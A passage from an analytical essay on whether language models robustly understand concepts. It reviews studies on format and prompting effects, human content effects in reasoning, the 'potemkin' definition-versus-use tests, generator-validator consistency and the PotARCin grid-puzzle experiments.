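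Format can also hide an ability. Models receive text as tokens, so they have no direct access to the letters in a word. When researchers turn a coloured grid into rows of digits, two squares that touch vertically end up far apart in the sequence. Researchers could test the effect of format by changing it while keeping the rule fixed, and by trying the awkward format on people too. Shlegeris and colleagues in effect tried an awkward format on people by having them guess tokens. When they counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap between people and models shrank considerably, although this also removed many rare names, on which models do better than people. Format can't explain GPT-4o's trouble with the ABAB poem, because the model correctly judged whether the same words rhymed when asked.

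Prompts are harder to judge, because a better prompt can give away part of the answer. Gupta found that asking models to check their answers raised accuracy, and that asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it further. Neither instruction contains a clue about the culprit, so the gains are fair evidence of an ability that the plain prompt did not bring out. Hinton's remark about the space in "oxy moron", however, told ChatGPT where the joke was. A control could point out a stray space in a sentence without a pun. If the model invented a double meaning there too, its success with Hinton's joke would be less impressive.

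Slips should be random, so researchers can test for them by asking a model the same questions repeatedly. Suppose a model gets 80% of answers right on a set of yes-or-no questions. If its errors are independent and equally likely on every question, taking the majority of five attempts would raise that to 94%. If it always gets the same fifth of the questions wrong, voting won't help. For long outputs, researchers can also start the model from correct positions partway through. A model that has learned the rule but sometimes slips should usually make the right next move from any of them, while one that hasn't learned the rule should keep failing at the same kind of position.

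Finally, the model may be too small or too old. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the mystery stories fell steeply as the stories got longer, while the larger models' accuracy barely fell. But supporters of this explanation could respond to any failure by saying that the next model will fix it. To make that claim testable, they would have to predict which failures will disappear, then test new models on unpublished questions. They should also check that the gap between defining a concept and using it shrinks, since the average score could rise without narrowing that gap.

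Even when one of these explanations is correct, the failure still matters, because a model that applies a concept only with the right prompt doesn't have robust understanding in the sense used here, though it may be closer to it than a model without the concept. Sutskever made a similar point in 2023, when he told Huang that the networks already had many capabilities and that the main obstacle was reliability. He expected a lot of progress on this within two years, but two and a half years later he told the story about the model that keeps swapping one bug for another.

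### Original proofs and long programs

The other main argument is based on what models have achieved. When a model proves an open conjecture, it can't be recalling the proof from its training data. The proof may reuse familiar techniques, as human proofs do, but the model has to choose them and fit them to a new problem.

A model is unlikely to get a long proof right by luck. If a proof has 200 steps and a model has a 90% chance of getting each one right, the chance that all of them are right is less than one in a billion. To succeed, the model must be far more accurate at each step or find and repair its own mistakes. Either way, it is using mathematical concepts consistently over a long proof. Repairing mistakes is also one of the abilities that robust understanding requires.

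A large program makes similar demands. For example, a decision in one file about how to store dates constrains code in hundreds of others, and a model that could describe the convention but not follow it would soon break something. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote in January that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, felt like "an inflection point", after which models could solve many much harder coding problems. This is an experienced user's impression, given without measurements.

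Sceptics can reply that a model with much less understanding would achieve the same successes by generating many candidates and checking them. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of a thousand will solve it about 63% of the time if it gets a thousand attempts and a reliable checker, so it makes sense to ask how many attempts a result took. This objection is weaker for the open problem that, according to Quanta Magazine, an OpenAI model solved in one shot, although a single attempt can include a long chain of thought with many false starts.

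The achievements are strong evidence against the claim that models only recombine phrases. They are weaker evidence about how well models handle everyday concepts, because people hear about the successes but seldom about how often the same model misapplied a simple concept.

### Beyond checkable answers

Since a computer can check results in mathematics and programming, reinforcement learning can reward millions of correct solutions there. No comparable check exists for whether a remark is ironic or a compromise is fair. Critics can therefore accept the achievements cited in the argument from achievement and still attribute them to intensive practice in fields that allow it, since Sutskever's student would also win competitions after 10,000 hours of contest problems.

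One reply from defenders is that developers are extending the training. In 2026, Yann Dubois of OpenAI discussed a move from rewards that a computer can verify to "messy user utility", according to The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*. This is still a direction of work, and it brings back the problem that human judges may reward answers that only look good.

A better reply is that reasoning skills already transfer beyond mathematics and code. The detective cases in *Watson & Holmes* are written in ordinary prose and require everyday knowledge about people and motives, and players answer in their own words. Reasoning models did markedly better on them than earlier models, although developers had trained reasoning mostly on mathematics and code. Still, each case has a definite solution, and the newer models may have improved partly for other reasons. A cleaner experiment would train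 a copy of a model with reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, then compare how consistently the copy and the original apply concepts such as irony or sunk cost to new cases.

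## The view that machine understanding differs in kind and human tests mismeasure it

The two views above disagree about how much language models understand, but both treat understanding as a single thing that comes in degrees. Other researchers doubt this. They think the question "does it understand?" has no single answer, and that tests made for people can make a model look better or worse than it is.

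### Several kinds of understanding

In a 2022 survey of 480 researchers in language processing, 51% thought a model trained only on text could one day understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49% thought it never could. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022; published in PNAS in 2023), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, take this kind of split as a sign that ideas about understanding based on people and animals are no longer adequate.

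Mitchell and Krakauer think human understanding depends on mental models of what causes what, which are compact and need little data. Astronomers, for example, moved from Ptolemy's epicycles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's account of gravity. A language model instead learns an enormous number of statistical links between words. One side of the debate says these links can never amount to understanding, and the other says that training turns them into concepts like ours. Mitchell and Krakauer add a third possibility, that the links never become humanlike concepts but still let a model do what those concepts let people do, and perhaps some things people can't. They compare this to AlphaZero's chess and AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes, which seem to rest on an "alien" form of intuition.

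If they are right, it becomes harder to say what counts as a shortcut. BERT, an early language model, came close to human accuracy on a test of which statement fits an argument. Researchers then found that words such as "not" were clues to the correct answer, and when they removed this pattern from the questions, BERT did no better than guessing. BERT was clearly using a shortcut, but a much larger model might combine so many patterns that no such change would make it fail. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether "shortcut" would still be the right word for that, and it probably wouldn't be. A model that applied the ABAB rule reliably in any setting would have robust understanding, however it did so. GPT-4o didn't apply the rule reliably, and saying that it has a different kind of understanding doesn't explain why.

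### When a score misleads

Tests made for people assume, among other things, that the person taking them hasn't memorised thousands of books and much of the internet, as Mitchell points out in The Yale Review. A bar exam may therefore predict how well a lawyer will do the job fairly accurately, but be a poor predictor for a model.

Tests can also miss an ability. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but in a puppet show they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They seem to expect things to fall, and may drop toys only because they can't control their hands well. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should make similar allowances for machines before concluding that the machines lack an ability.

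His examples are mostly networks that classify images. One labelled a pattern of visual noise "crossword puzzle", which no person would do unprompted. But the network had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and none meant "looks a bit like a crossword". When Zhou and Firestone had people choose from a few of the same labels, the people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. Other researchers gave networks a human limitation by passing images through a simulated retina. They altered a photograph of a cat until these networks classified it as a dog. People who glimpsed the altered picture also tended to see a dog.

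Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the argument to language models. They complain that researchers readily discount a model's successes as performance without competence but seldom consider that a failure might hide competence. A model may fail because the test demands an extra skill. Some models do badly when asked whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English, but do better when researchers compare the probabilities the models give the two sentences. A model may also fail because it has too little computation. One experimental model can process a sentence internally for more or fewer rounds before answering. It had to say what was too big when someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars had to get larger jars. After a few rounds it favoured "jars", and after more rounds, with the same weights,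 it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

Millière and Rathkopf also object to dismissing a method just because people don't use it. They argue that a network can add if it uses a general procedure, even an unfamiliar one, but not if it looks up memorised sums. This standard is reasonable, and it is still hard for models to meet, because a procedure that breaks when the wording changes isn't general.

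### People are brittle too

Critics sometimes score models against an inflated idea of human competence, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. The risk is greatest when nobody gives the same test to people, and the study with the ABAB poem had no human baseline. Even with a human baseline, the test conditions may differ. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people beat language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

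The best evidence of human brittleness comes from logical reasoning. The argument "all students read, and some people who read write essays, so some students write essays" sounds right but is invalid, since the essay writers might all be non-students. Far fewer people accept the argument when "write essays" is replaced with "are professors", although the logic is identical. Psychologists call this a content effect. In a classic experiment, people accepted invalid arguments 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable.

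Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, wrote three kinds of new problems and gave them to people and to models from 2022 and 2023, including PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. The easiest were questions such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas. People and models usually answered these correctly, and the researchers detected no effect of content on accuracy. On arguments like the one about students, people and all the models were more accurate when the logically correct answer was also the believable one. Their main error was to accept believable conclusions whether or not they followed.

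The third task was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The cards to turn over are D and 7, because only a D without a 3 would break the rule. Most people choose D and 3. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". In an earlier study, even academic mathematicians got the abstract version right less than half the time.

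Lampinen and colleagues asked for exactly two cards, so a random choice would be right one time in six. People overall did not do significantly better than chance. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. The models were generally more accurate than the people and also did better on realistic rules, though the difference was only marginally significant for two of them. Prompting a strong model to reason step by step could also make it fairly accurate on arbitrary rules.

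A model's trouble with strange content doesn't show that it lacks the concept of a valid argument, unless most people lack it too. Before calling a model brittle, researchers need to check whether the same change also makes people fail. But this defense applies only to failures that people share, and GPT-4o's trouble with the ABAB poem probably isn't one of them.

People and models also made different errors. On the Wason task, people tended to pick the two cards named in the rule. Models did this less and were more likely to pick the card that doesn't meet the rule's "if" condition and so can't break the rule. This may mean that they reason differently, but people clicked on cards one at a time while models gave both in one answer, and changing the scoring made some models' errors look more human.

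The resemblance may arise because models copy mistakes from text that people wrote, or because they learn, as people do, that believable conclusions are usually true. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs* tested 14 newer models in 2025 and found that most still did better when logic agreed with intuition.

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) also reports that worked examples in the prompt lowered accuracy, whereas Lampinen and colleagues found that they helped slightly. According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), researchers who traced the computation inside models found reasoning mechanisms that don't depend on content but are entangled with knowledge of the world. That would mean the models have real reasoning competence but their world knowledge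 interferes with it.

### Methods from research on babies and animals

Mitchell proposes a remedy in *Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models* (AI Magazine, 2026). She wants researchers to watch for their own tendency to see human traits in machines, run controls for other explanations, vary the test items, and investigate how a system gets its answers. She also wants them to separate performance from competence, study errors, and publish negative results.

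Her account of a 2025 lecture, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, illustrates the value of such controls with Clever Hans, a horse in early 20th-century Germany that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof, even when his trainer was away. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if he couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans was using small changes in the questioner's expression as cues to stop tapping.

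In 2007, researchers reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped a climber up a hill to one that pushed the climber down. In 2012, a second group noticed that the climber bounced at the top only in the helping scene. When they made it bounce in both scenes, the preference disappeared. The first group's lead author replied in 2015 that changes to the scenes might have hidden the climber's goal. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference.

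This is a much tougher test than most claims about language models get, but it took 17 years, and developers replace their models every few months. Researchers can at least reuse the controls on each new model. Controls can also provide evidence in a model's favor. On some puzzles shown as images, models stated the right rule but got the answer wrong because they misread the grid.

### Abilities that the tests leave out

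Better controls don't help with abilities that nobody tests. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, list six that they think are scarce in both training data and tests, because they leave few traces in what people write:

- metacognition, which includes monitoring one's own work
- cognitive flexibility, or changing a strategy that isn't working
- lifelong learning
- abductive reasoning, the leap from observations to a new explanation
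- social and common-sense reasoning
- emotional intelligence

As an example, the researchers asked GPT-5.1-Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, all from late 2025, to build a web app with three chess puzzles in which White can win in one move. They ran the request ten times per model. The models wrote competent code for a board with movable pieces, but none could reliably complete the task, most often because the chess positions were invalid. In separate sessions, Claude Code never switched to checking positions with the chess software it had already imported, despite repeated feedback. The researchers say a novice programmer might struggle with the movable pieces but would check that the puzzles worked.

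They also used GPT-5.2 to classify the 37 benchmarks in the launch documents for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Nearly all tested abilities on which AI has already made partial progress, such as planning and logical reasoning. The two clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2 and a test of customer support. This shows only what companies choose to report at a launch. Other abilities are tested elsewhere, and psychologists have been giving models tests of social reasoning for years.

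Mineault and colleagues' most interesting evidence concerns long tasks. They model the chance of completing a task of length t as

S(t) = 0.8^((t/t₈₀)^k),

where t₈₀ is the length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time. If the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, k is 1. A lower k means that the risk falls as the task goes on. They estimate k at 0.68 for models since GPT-4 and 0.36 for people. On tasks ten times as long as t₈₀, the formula gives a success rate of 11% at constant risk, 34% for models and 60% for people. Mineault and colleagues suggest that people are better at noticing and recovering from mistakes. But people also differ in skill, and averaging experts with novices would produce a lower k even if nobody ever recovered from a mistake.

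They propose training models on records of how people think, such as eye movements, spoken reasoning and brain activity, partly because people can more easily anticipate and correct humanlike mistakes. This fits poorly with Millière and Rathkopf's point that a good method needn't be human. A list of abilities based on human psychology may also miss those that only machines have. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which sets out a similar list, predicts that researchers will find some.

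### Whether the view can be tested

If successes can be attributed to shortcuts and failures to unfair tests, a determined defender can explain away any result. Proposing new kinds of understanding makes this easier. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that Mitchell and Krakauer neither define understanding nor say how to evaluate it.

Some linguists doubt that the distinction between performance and competence applies to models. People struggle with deeply nested sentences because their working memory is limited. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that there is no reason to think more time or memory would change how current models handle such sentences. That may be true of grammar, but the glow stick example shows that it isn't true of models in general.

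Fair tests sometimes confirm a gap, which is the best reply to the charge that the view is unfalsifiable. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone gives a similar case for machines. Researchers trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all stayed at or near chance. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Poor vision couldn't explain the failure, people and networks had the same two answers to choose from, and even ducklings can do similar tasks. Firestone concludes that these networks, which were much simpler than today's language models, really lacked the ability.

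He admits that some other test might still reveal it. Defenders of a model therefore need to say in advance what is interfering with it, and accept the result once researchers remove the interference. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests a way to do this for language, by treating the probabilities a model gives to sentences as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. If GPT-4o gave "soft" a higher probability than "about" in the ABAB poem without any instructions to follow, the prompt couldn't be the cause. Millière and Rathkopf recommend looking inside the network for whatever is interfering, but warn that researchers can find structures there that contribute little to its behavior.

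The claim that there are different kinds of understanding is harder to test, but Mitchell and Krakauer say where each kind should work best. They expect large statistical models to do better on problems that need huge amounts of recorded knowledge, and people to do better where knowledge is limited and causes are clear. If a model worked out unfamiliar causal rules from a few examples as well as people do, that would be evidence against their view.

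## Can models use the concepts they define?

GPT-4o's botched ABAB poem comes from a study that Mancoridis and colleagues published in June 2025. They wanted to know how often a model defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it, and what that means for the exams people use to judge models. They call such a failure a potemkin, after the Potemkin villages, which supposedly had nothing behind their elaborate fronts.

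### What an exam can show

Their framework starts with X, the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as poems that may or may not be haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function

f: X → {0, 1}

that gives 1 to every text it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. Exactly one interpretation, f*, is correct. The set Fₕ contains all the interpretations that people might hold, including mistaken ones.

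An examiner can't ask someone about every possible poem, but people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake. A keystone S is a minimal set of questions that exposes all such mistakes. In symbols,

if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

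Suppose people had only three ideas of what a haiku is: the correct 5-7-5 pattern, 5-8-5, or any poem of three lines. A single 5-8-5 poem would then be a keystone, because only someone with the correct idea would reject it. A model that follows the 5-7-5 rule but also rejects every poem that mentions a city would pass this exam by rejecting the 5-8-5 poem. But it would also reject a valid haiku about Paris, and that haiku is a potemkin. No examiner would think to include it, because no person misunderstands haiku in this way.

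If Fₗ is the set of interpretations that models might have, an exam for people is also valid for models if Fₗ = Fₕ. The exam would still work without this equality if every mistaken interpretation in Fₗ led to a wrong answer on at least one keystone question. But nobody can list everything in Fₗ, so the only way to find out whether the exam works for models is to look for potemkins. Without that check, a model's score of 95% on a sample of exam questions predicts a score of about 95% on similar questions, but little about how well the model can use the same concepts in other ways.

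The framework also assumes that a model has one interpretation of each concept. A model that accepts a poem as an example of a concept in one conversation and rejects it in another doesn't have a single interpretation, so Mancoridis and colleagues tested for this inconsistency separately.

### Seven models and 32 concepts

The study tested Llama 3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. Only DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model. The 32 concepts were 12 literary techniques (such as slant rhyme), 9 ideas from game theory (such as a zero-sum game) and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy).

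The keystone was a single request to define the concept. The researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves and accepted 94.2% of them. Whenever a model had defined a concept correctly, they counted its mistakes on three kinds of task:

- Classification: say whether an example is a true instance of the concept.
- Generation: write a new instance that meets extra conditions, such as being about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity".
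- Editing: change an example so that it becomes an instance, or stops being one.

The overall potemkin rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. These numbers are not on the same scale. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions gets half of them wrong, so the researchers doubled the classification error to make guessing score 1:

potemkin rate = 2 × share of wrong answers.

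A rate of 0.55 therefore means the models got about 28% of the classifications wrong. The rates for generation and editing are plain error rates, so the models failed 40% of those tasks. At least one online critic halved all three columns, which makes the error rates for generation and editing look half as high as they were. The detailed results rule out that interpretation. In game theory, Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL have generation rates of 1.00 with a standard error of zero, so they failed every time. If 1.00 were a doubled score, they would have failed half the time, and with about nine answers each, the standard error would be around 0.33.

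Doubling the error rate is a reasonable way to show how close a model is to guessing, but it makes the headline figure easy to misread. The undoubled rate of 28% is still high for models that had just defined the concepts correctly.

### What the errors were

These averages combine very different results from the three domains. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified only 9% of the game theory examples, the lowest rate of any model, but 41% of the examples of psychological biases, which tied for the highest. A computer or an economist can settle whether a strategy is dominant. For the biases, models had to judge whether the author of a post on Reddit's "Am I Overreacting" forum showed, for example, "naive cynicism", the habit of assuming that other people are selfish. The correct answer was the majority vote of three psychologists. Thoughtful people could disagree about many such posts, so some of the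 41% may reflect debatable labels.

Generation shows the reverse pattern. Claude 3.5 made no mistakes when asked to write a passage that showed two biases and avoided a third. GPT-4o failed 78% of the game theory tasks, some of which required a lot of calculation. One asked for a three-by-three payoff table with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse. A student who understood Pareto optimality could still miscount. Game theory also supplied 630 of the 791 editing answers, so the overall editing rate mostly reflects how well models can alter payoff tables.

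These details make the 40% figures weaker evidence of how well models use concepts. Classification is the cleanest test of the three because it adds no extra conditions, and in the literary domain it also requires little calculation. The models still misclassified between 20% and 33% of the literary examples.

### Do people pass this test?

Mancoridis and colleagues have no human baseline, so they can't rule out that people would fail the same tasks. To address this concern, they point to mistakes that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make. GPT-4o's answer "soft" is a convincing example. But they selected these examples for that purpose, so we can't use them to estimate what share of the other failures people would also make.

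People can pass exams without understanding the material. Carlson and Oehrtman report that only 7% of students with an A in college algebra could give a correct example of a function whose outputs are all equal, such as f(x) = 5. When asked for f(x + a), 43% of A-students tried to add a to the end of the formula for f(x). If f(x) = x² + 1, this gives x² + 1 + a instead of (x + a)² + 1. They usually justified this with a memorised rule.

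By the framework's own definition, an exam that these students passed was not a keystone for the concept of a function. Reciting a definition may not be one either, in which case a model that defines a concept and then misuses it may be making a mistake that people make too. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this. In a further analysis, they required a model to give the definition and also classify several examples correctly, then checked whether it classified ten more correctly. The longer keystone helped only modestly, but ten out of ten is a demanding standard, since a model with 90% accuracy on independent questions would reach it only 35% of the time.

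A model that can write a good definition may still fail to recognise one. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a faulty copy of each by deleting a phrase or swapping key words. GPT-5.2 and most of the other models easily caught the faulty definitions but also rejected many real ones, sometimes for invented reasons. The researchers had expected models to accept the real definitions and struggle with the faulty ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was too lenient, often accepting a definition after noticing something wrong with it. Some rejections may be reasonable, because other glossaries word the same terms differently. Still, the models seem to differ in strictness as well as knowledge, which matters for any test that asks a model to judge its own work.

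### Do models accept their own answers?

A model might have a wrong but stable idea of a concept, like a person who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, or it might have no stable idea at all. Researchers can distinguish these cases by having a model produce an example of the concept and then asking it, in a new conversation, whether the example is correct.

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but said "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) starts from this example and tests whether models' judgments of answers match the answers they give. In some tasks, the researchers asked for a wrong answer half the time, and counted the model as consistent only if it accepted the answers it was asked to get right and rejected the others. Without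 the wrong answers, a model that approved everything would score 100%. In the other tasks, the model had to pick out its own answer from two options in random order. Guessing scores 50% in both kinds of task.

GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time. Its consistency was 95% on factual questions but only 62% on a puzzle that involved changing one number in a sum to reach a new total. The same year, *The Generative AI Paradox* proposed more broadly that models, unlike people, may be able to create things they don't understand.

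Li and colleagues also reduced this inconsistency by training models further on only the cases where their answers and judgements matched. For Alpaca-30B, a small open model, consistency rose from 60% to 93%. Its answers and judgements both became more accurate, although the extra training didn't indicate which answers were right. The improvement carried over to writing styles that weren't in that training. At least some of the inconsistency was therefore fairly easy to remove.

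Later researchers have asked for more than agreement on a model's own answers. *RankAlign* (2025) argues that the two roles should agree across all the candidate answers, including ones the model would never have produced. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) defines a consistent model as one that gives some probability to every answer it would judge valid and none to any other. The two sets of probabilities needn't match, because a model asked to name a prime number has to divide its probability among 2, 3, 5 and many others, but it can be certain that each one is prime when asked to judge it.

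In the potemkin study, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five instances and five non-instances of each concept, then judge whether each was an instance. They again doubled the rate of contradiction to get a score, so the overall incoherence of 0.22 means that models contradicted themselves 11% of the time. GPT-4o did so 32% of the time (a score of 0.64), and the reasoning model o3-mini less than 2% (0.03). DeepSeek-R1 also did better than DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without the reasoning training. But Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL, which aren't reasoning models, contradicted themselves less than 7% of the time, so the extra reasoning can't be the only thing that matters.

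A low score here shows only that a model is consistent. Qwen2-VL rarely contradicted itself but made the most mistakes in classification and generation.

### The "lower bound"

Mancoridis and colleagues also built an automatic test that needs no human graders. A model first answers a question from MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark. If the answer is correct, the model writes five more questions about the same concept and answers them. It then makes a copy of each answer with a subtle error added, and grades both versions in a new conversation. Marking the original wrong or the altered copy right counts as a potemkin.

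In one example, Claude correctly identifies people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents as second cousins. It then writes a question asking how two people are related if one's father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. It correctly answers that they are third cousins, but disagrees with that answer when grading it.

The result was 0.62, which the researchers call a lower bound on the potemkin rate. They reason that if the grader rejects an answer, either the answer or the grade must be wrong, and either error reveals a misunderstanding. The true rate could be higher, because the grader might approve a wrong answer.

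The 0.62 in this argument is another doubled score, so models disagreed with themselves in 31% of cases. A disagreement can come from a wrong answer or a wrong grade. A model that got 19% of answers wrong and, independently, 19% of grades wrong would disagree with itself about 31% of the time. So 31% can be a lower bound on how often at least one of the two steps fails, but not on how often a model gets a question wrong.

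The third problem is that a wrong step may not involve the concept. The grading instructions allow a pass only if an answer and all its reasoning are completely correct, so a strict grader might reject a good answer over a trivial point. In the other half of the test, a model might fail to introduce a real error and then correctly approve the result. This could help explain why the two tests give such different results. Claude 3.5 was among the most incoherent models on the 32 concepts but had the lowest score on the automatic test, while o3-mini was the most coherent on the concepts and scored 0.66 on the automatic test.

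### Newer models and a warning about consistency

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) repeated the self-grading idea with ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 12 tests and 491 concepts from medicine, finance and general knowledge. Models recognised 94% of the valid examples they had written and 83% of the invalid ones. But when they had to give a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then spot that something was missing, they succeeded only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

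GPT-4o, which had often contradicted itself in 2025, was close to perfect on several of these tests. The new study took its concepts from benchmark questions and counted multiple-choice questions only if the model had answered them correctly, which probably left out many of the concepts the model handles worst. Whatever the reason for the difference, one incoherence score doesn't describe a model in general.

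Some apparent contradictions may again come from strict judging. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to name an example of a concept and list several things that were true of it. It later accepted only 39% of these lists as correct, but it always detected when it had deliberately included something false. A judge that is very reluctant to call every item on a list true would produce both results, even if it understood the concept.

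Mancoridis and Hitzig's main finding is that more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes that doctors had identified in AI medical advice, such as failing to ask enough about a fainting episode. This held even after the researchers adjusted for scores on a medical exam. It is weak evidence of a general rule, because the study compared only about nine models, and within a single model consistency didn't predict which concepts caused mistakes. The link also became much weaker without the test on incomplete explanations. It is still plausible, because a model that doesn't detect gaps in its advice would both leave them in and approve the result.

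### The same test with grid puzzles

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, moved the potemkin test to ARC, where a program can check every answer. In one ARC puzzle, each row of a three-by-three grid contains one grey cell, and its position determines what colour the whole row becomes. The standard test asks only for one new output grid. Beger and colleagues tested five other uses of the rule, each in a new conversation:

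- Definition: write a program that carries out the rule.
- Classification: judge whether five pairs of grids follow it, with no mistakes.
- Generation: make a new pair that follows it.
- Editing: repair a pair that breaks it.
- Inversion: find an input that would produce a given output.

They used the 400 public training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the original version, and ran everything twice. The table shows the results in percent, and its last column is explained below.

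| Model | Standard test | Definition | Classification | Generation | Editing | Inversion | All five | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 88.0 | 85.8 | 88.2 | 58.2 | 40.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 66.8 | 71.5 | 78.9 | 88.2 | 91.0 | 37.6 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 73.6 | 83.8 | 77.2 | 84.0 | 85.1 | 46.6 | 34.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 56.6 | 42.4 | 64.6 | 68.6 | 76.6 | 20.6 | 8.1 |
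| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 64.5 | 63.5 | 71.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 | 38.6 | 20.1 |

The three proprietary models scored highest when solving the puzzles in the standard way, at 84–89%. Across all five models, only 21–58% of attempts succeeded at every use of the rule. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest standard score but succeeded at every use about as often as Claude Opus 4.6.

Much of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass every test. A model that passes each of five independent tests 85% of the time will pass all five only 44% of the time (0.85⁵). Classification adds to the drop because passing it takes five correct judgements. GPT-5.4 got about 96% of the individual judgements right, but got all five right in only 84% of the sets.

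Beger and colleagues allow for this by multiplying each model's five scores together, which gives the last column. Every model's combined score was 7 to 19 points higher than this product, because some puzzles are easier than others in all five ways. If a model either had a rule completely or didn't have it at all, it would pass or fail all five uses together, and its combined score would equal its lowest single score. For GPT-5.4, that would be 74%. Its actual combined score was 47%, closer to the 34% expected if the five tests were independent, so GPT-5.4 often managed some uses of a rule and failed others.

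### Slips or missing rules?

Random slips could also produce this pattern, and GPT-5.4 made many. It passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in the other, but on only 146 puzzles in both. Beger and colleagues then tried ten new versions of the tests on each of 20 puzzles it had passed. It failed at least once on 15 of them, and its average pass rate was 70%. If every puzzle had that same pass rate, it would have passed all ten versions on about 3% of puzzles, but it did so on 25%. So it seems to have grasped some rules much better than others.

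They also asked whether testing several uses reveals more failures than repeating one. On the same 20 puzzles, trying five different uses once each exposed a failure 25.5% of the time, compared with 20.2% for trying one typical use five times. They consider this the main practical argument for varied tests.

Testing different uses would expose somewhat more failures than repeating a typical one even if every failure were random, at least if "typical" means an average over the five uses. Suppose a model never fails at editing and fails at generation half the time. Trying each once exposes a failure 50% of the time. Trying editing twice never exposes one, and trying generation twice does so 75% of the time, which averages 37.5%. The difference in the study also depended heavily on generation. Without it, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. Testing several uses is still sensible because nobody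 knows in advance which one a model will do badly at, but this experiment is weak evidence that variety reveals a different kind of failure.

To save money, the researchers mostly ran the models at low reasoning effort. This probably matters a lot, since turning off Claude's thinking altogether cut its combined score from 37.6% to 21.8%. More thinking might raise the scores in the table, though the study doesn't show by how much.

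Some of the "wrong" pairs in the classification test are also debatable. A few examples seldom determine a rule completely, so a pair that breaks the intended rule may follow another rule that fits the examples equally well. In the puzzle with grey cells, the examples don't show what should happen in a wider grid. One set of test grids divides wider rows into three regions, a reasonable extension that a solver couldn't be expected to guess. When Beger and colleagues checked the models' programs on this broader set for all the puzzles, only about 3% passed. They therefore used narrower test grids for the main results, but this doesn't remove the problem completely.

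### New puzzles

The public puzzles have been online for years, and the developers of some of these models are known to have trained on them. Beger and colleagues therefore made 50 new puzzles, called P-ARC. On these, standard scores fell to between 17% and 64%, and the models passed all five tests only 1–8% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on both measures.

These scores don't separate the effects of unfamiliarity and difficulty, because the researchers think the new puzzles are harder than those in ARC-AGI-1. The classification test was also especially demanding. Models accepted between 47% and 71% of the wrong answers that people had produced or designed for these puzzles, and MiniMax M2.5 did slightly worse overall than a program that rejected everything. The research team checked that at least one person other than a puzzle's author could solve it in the standard way. Nobody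 measured how often people would pass all five tests, so these results also lack a human baseline.

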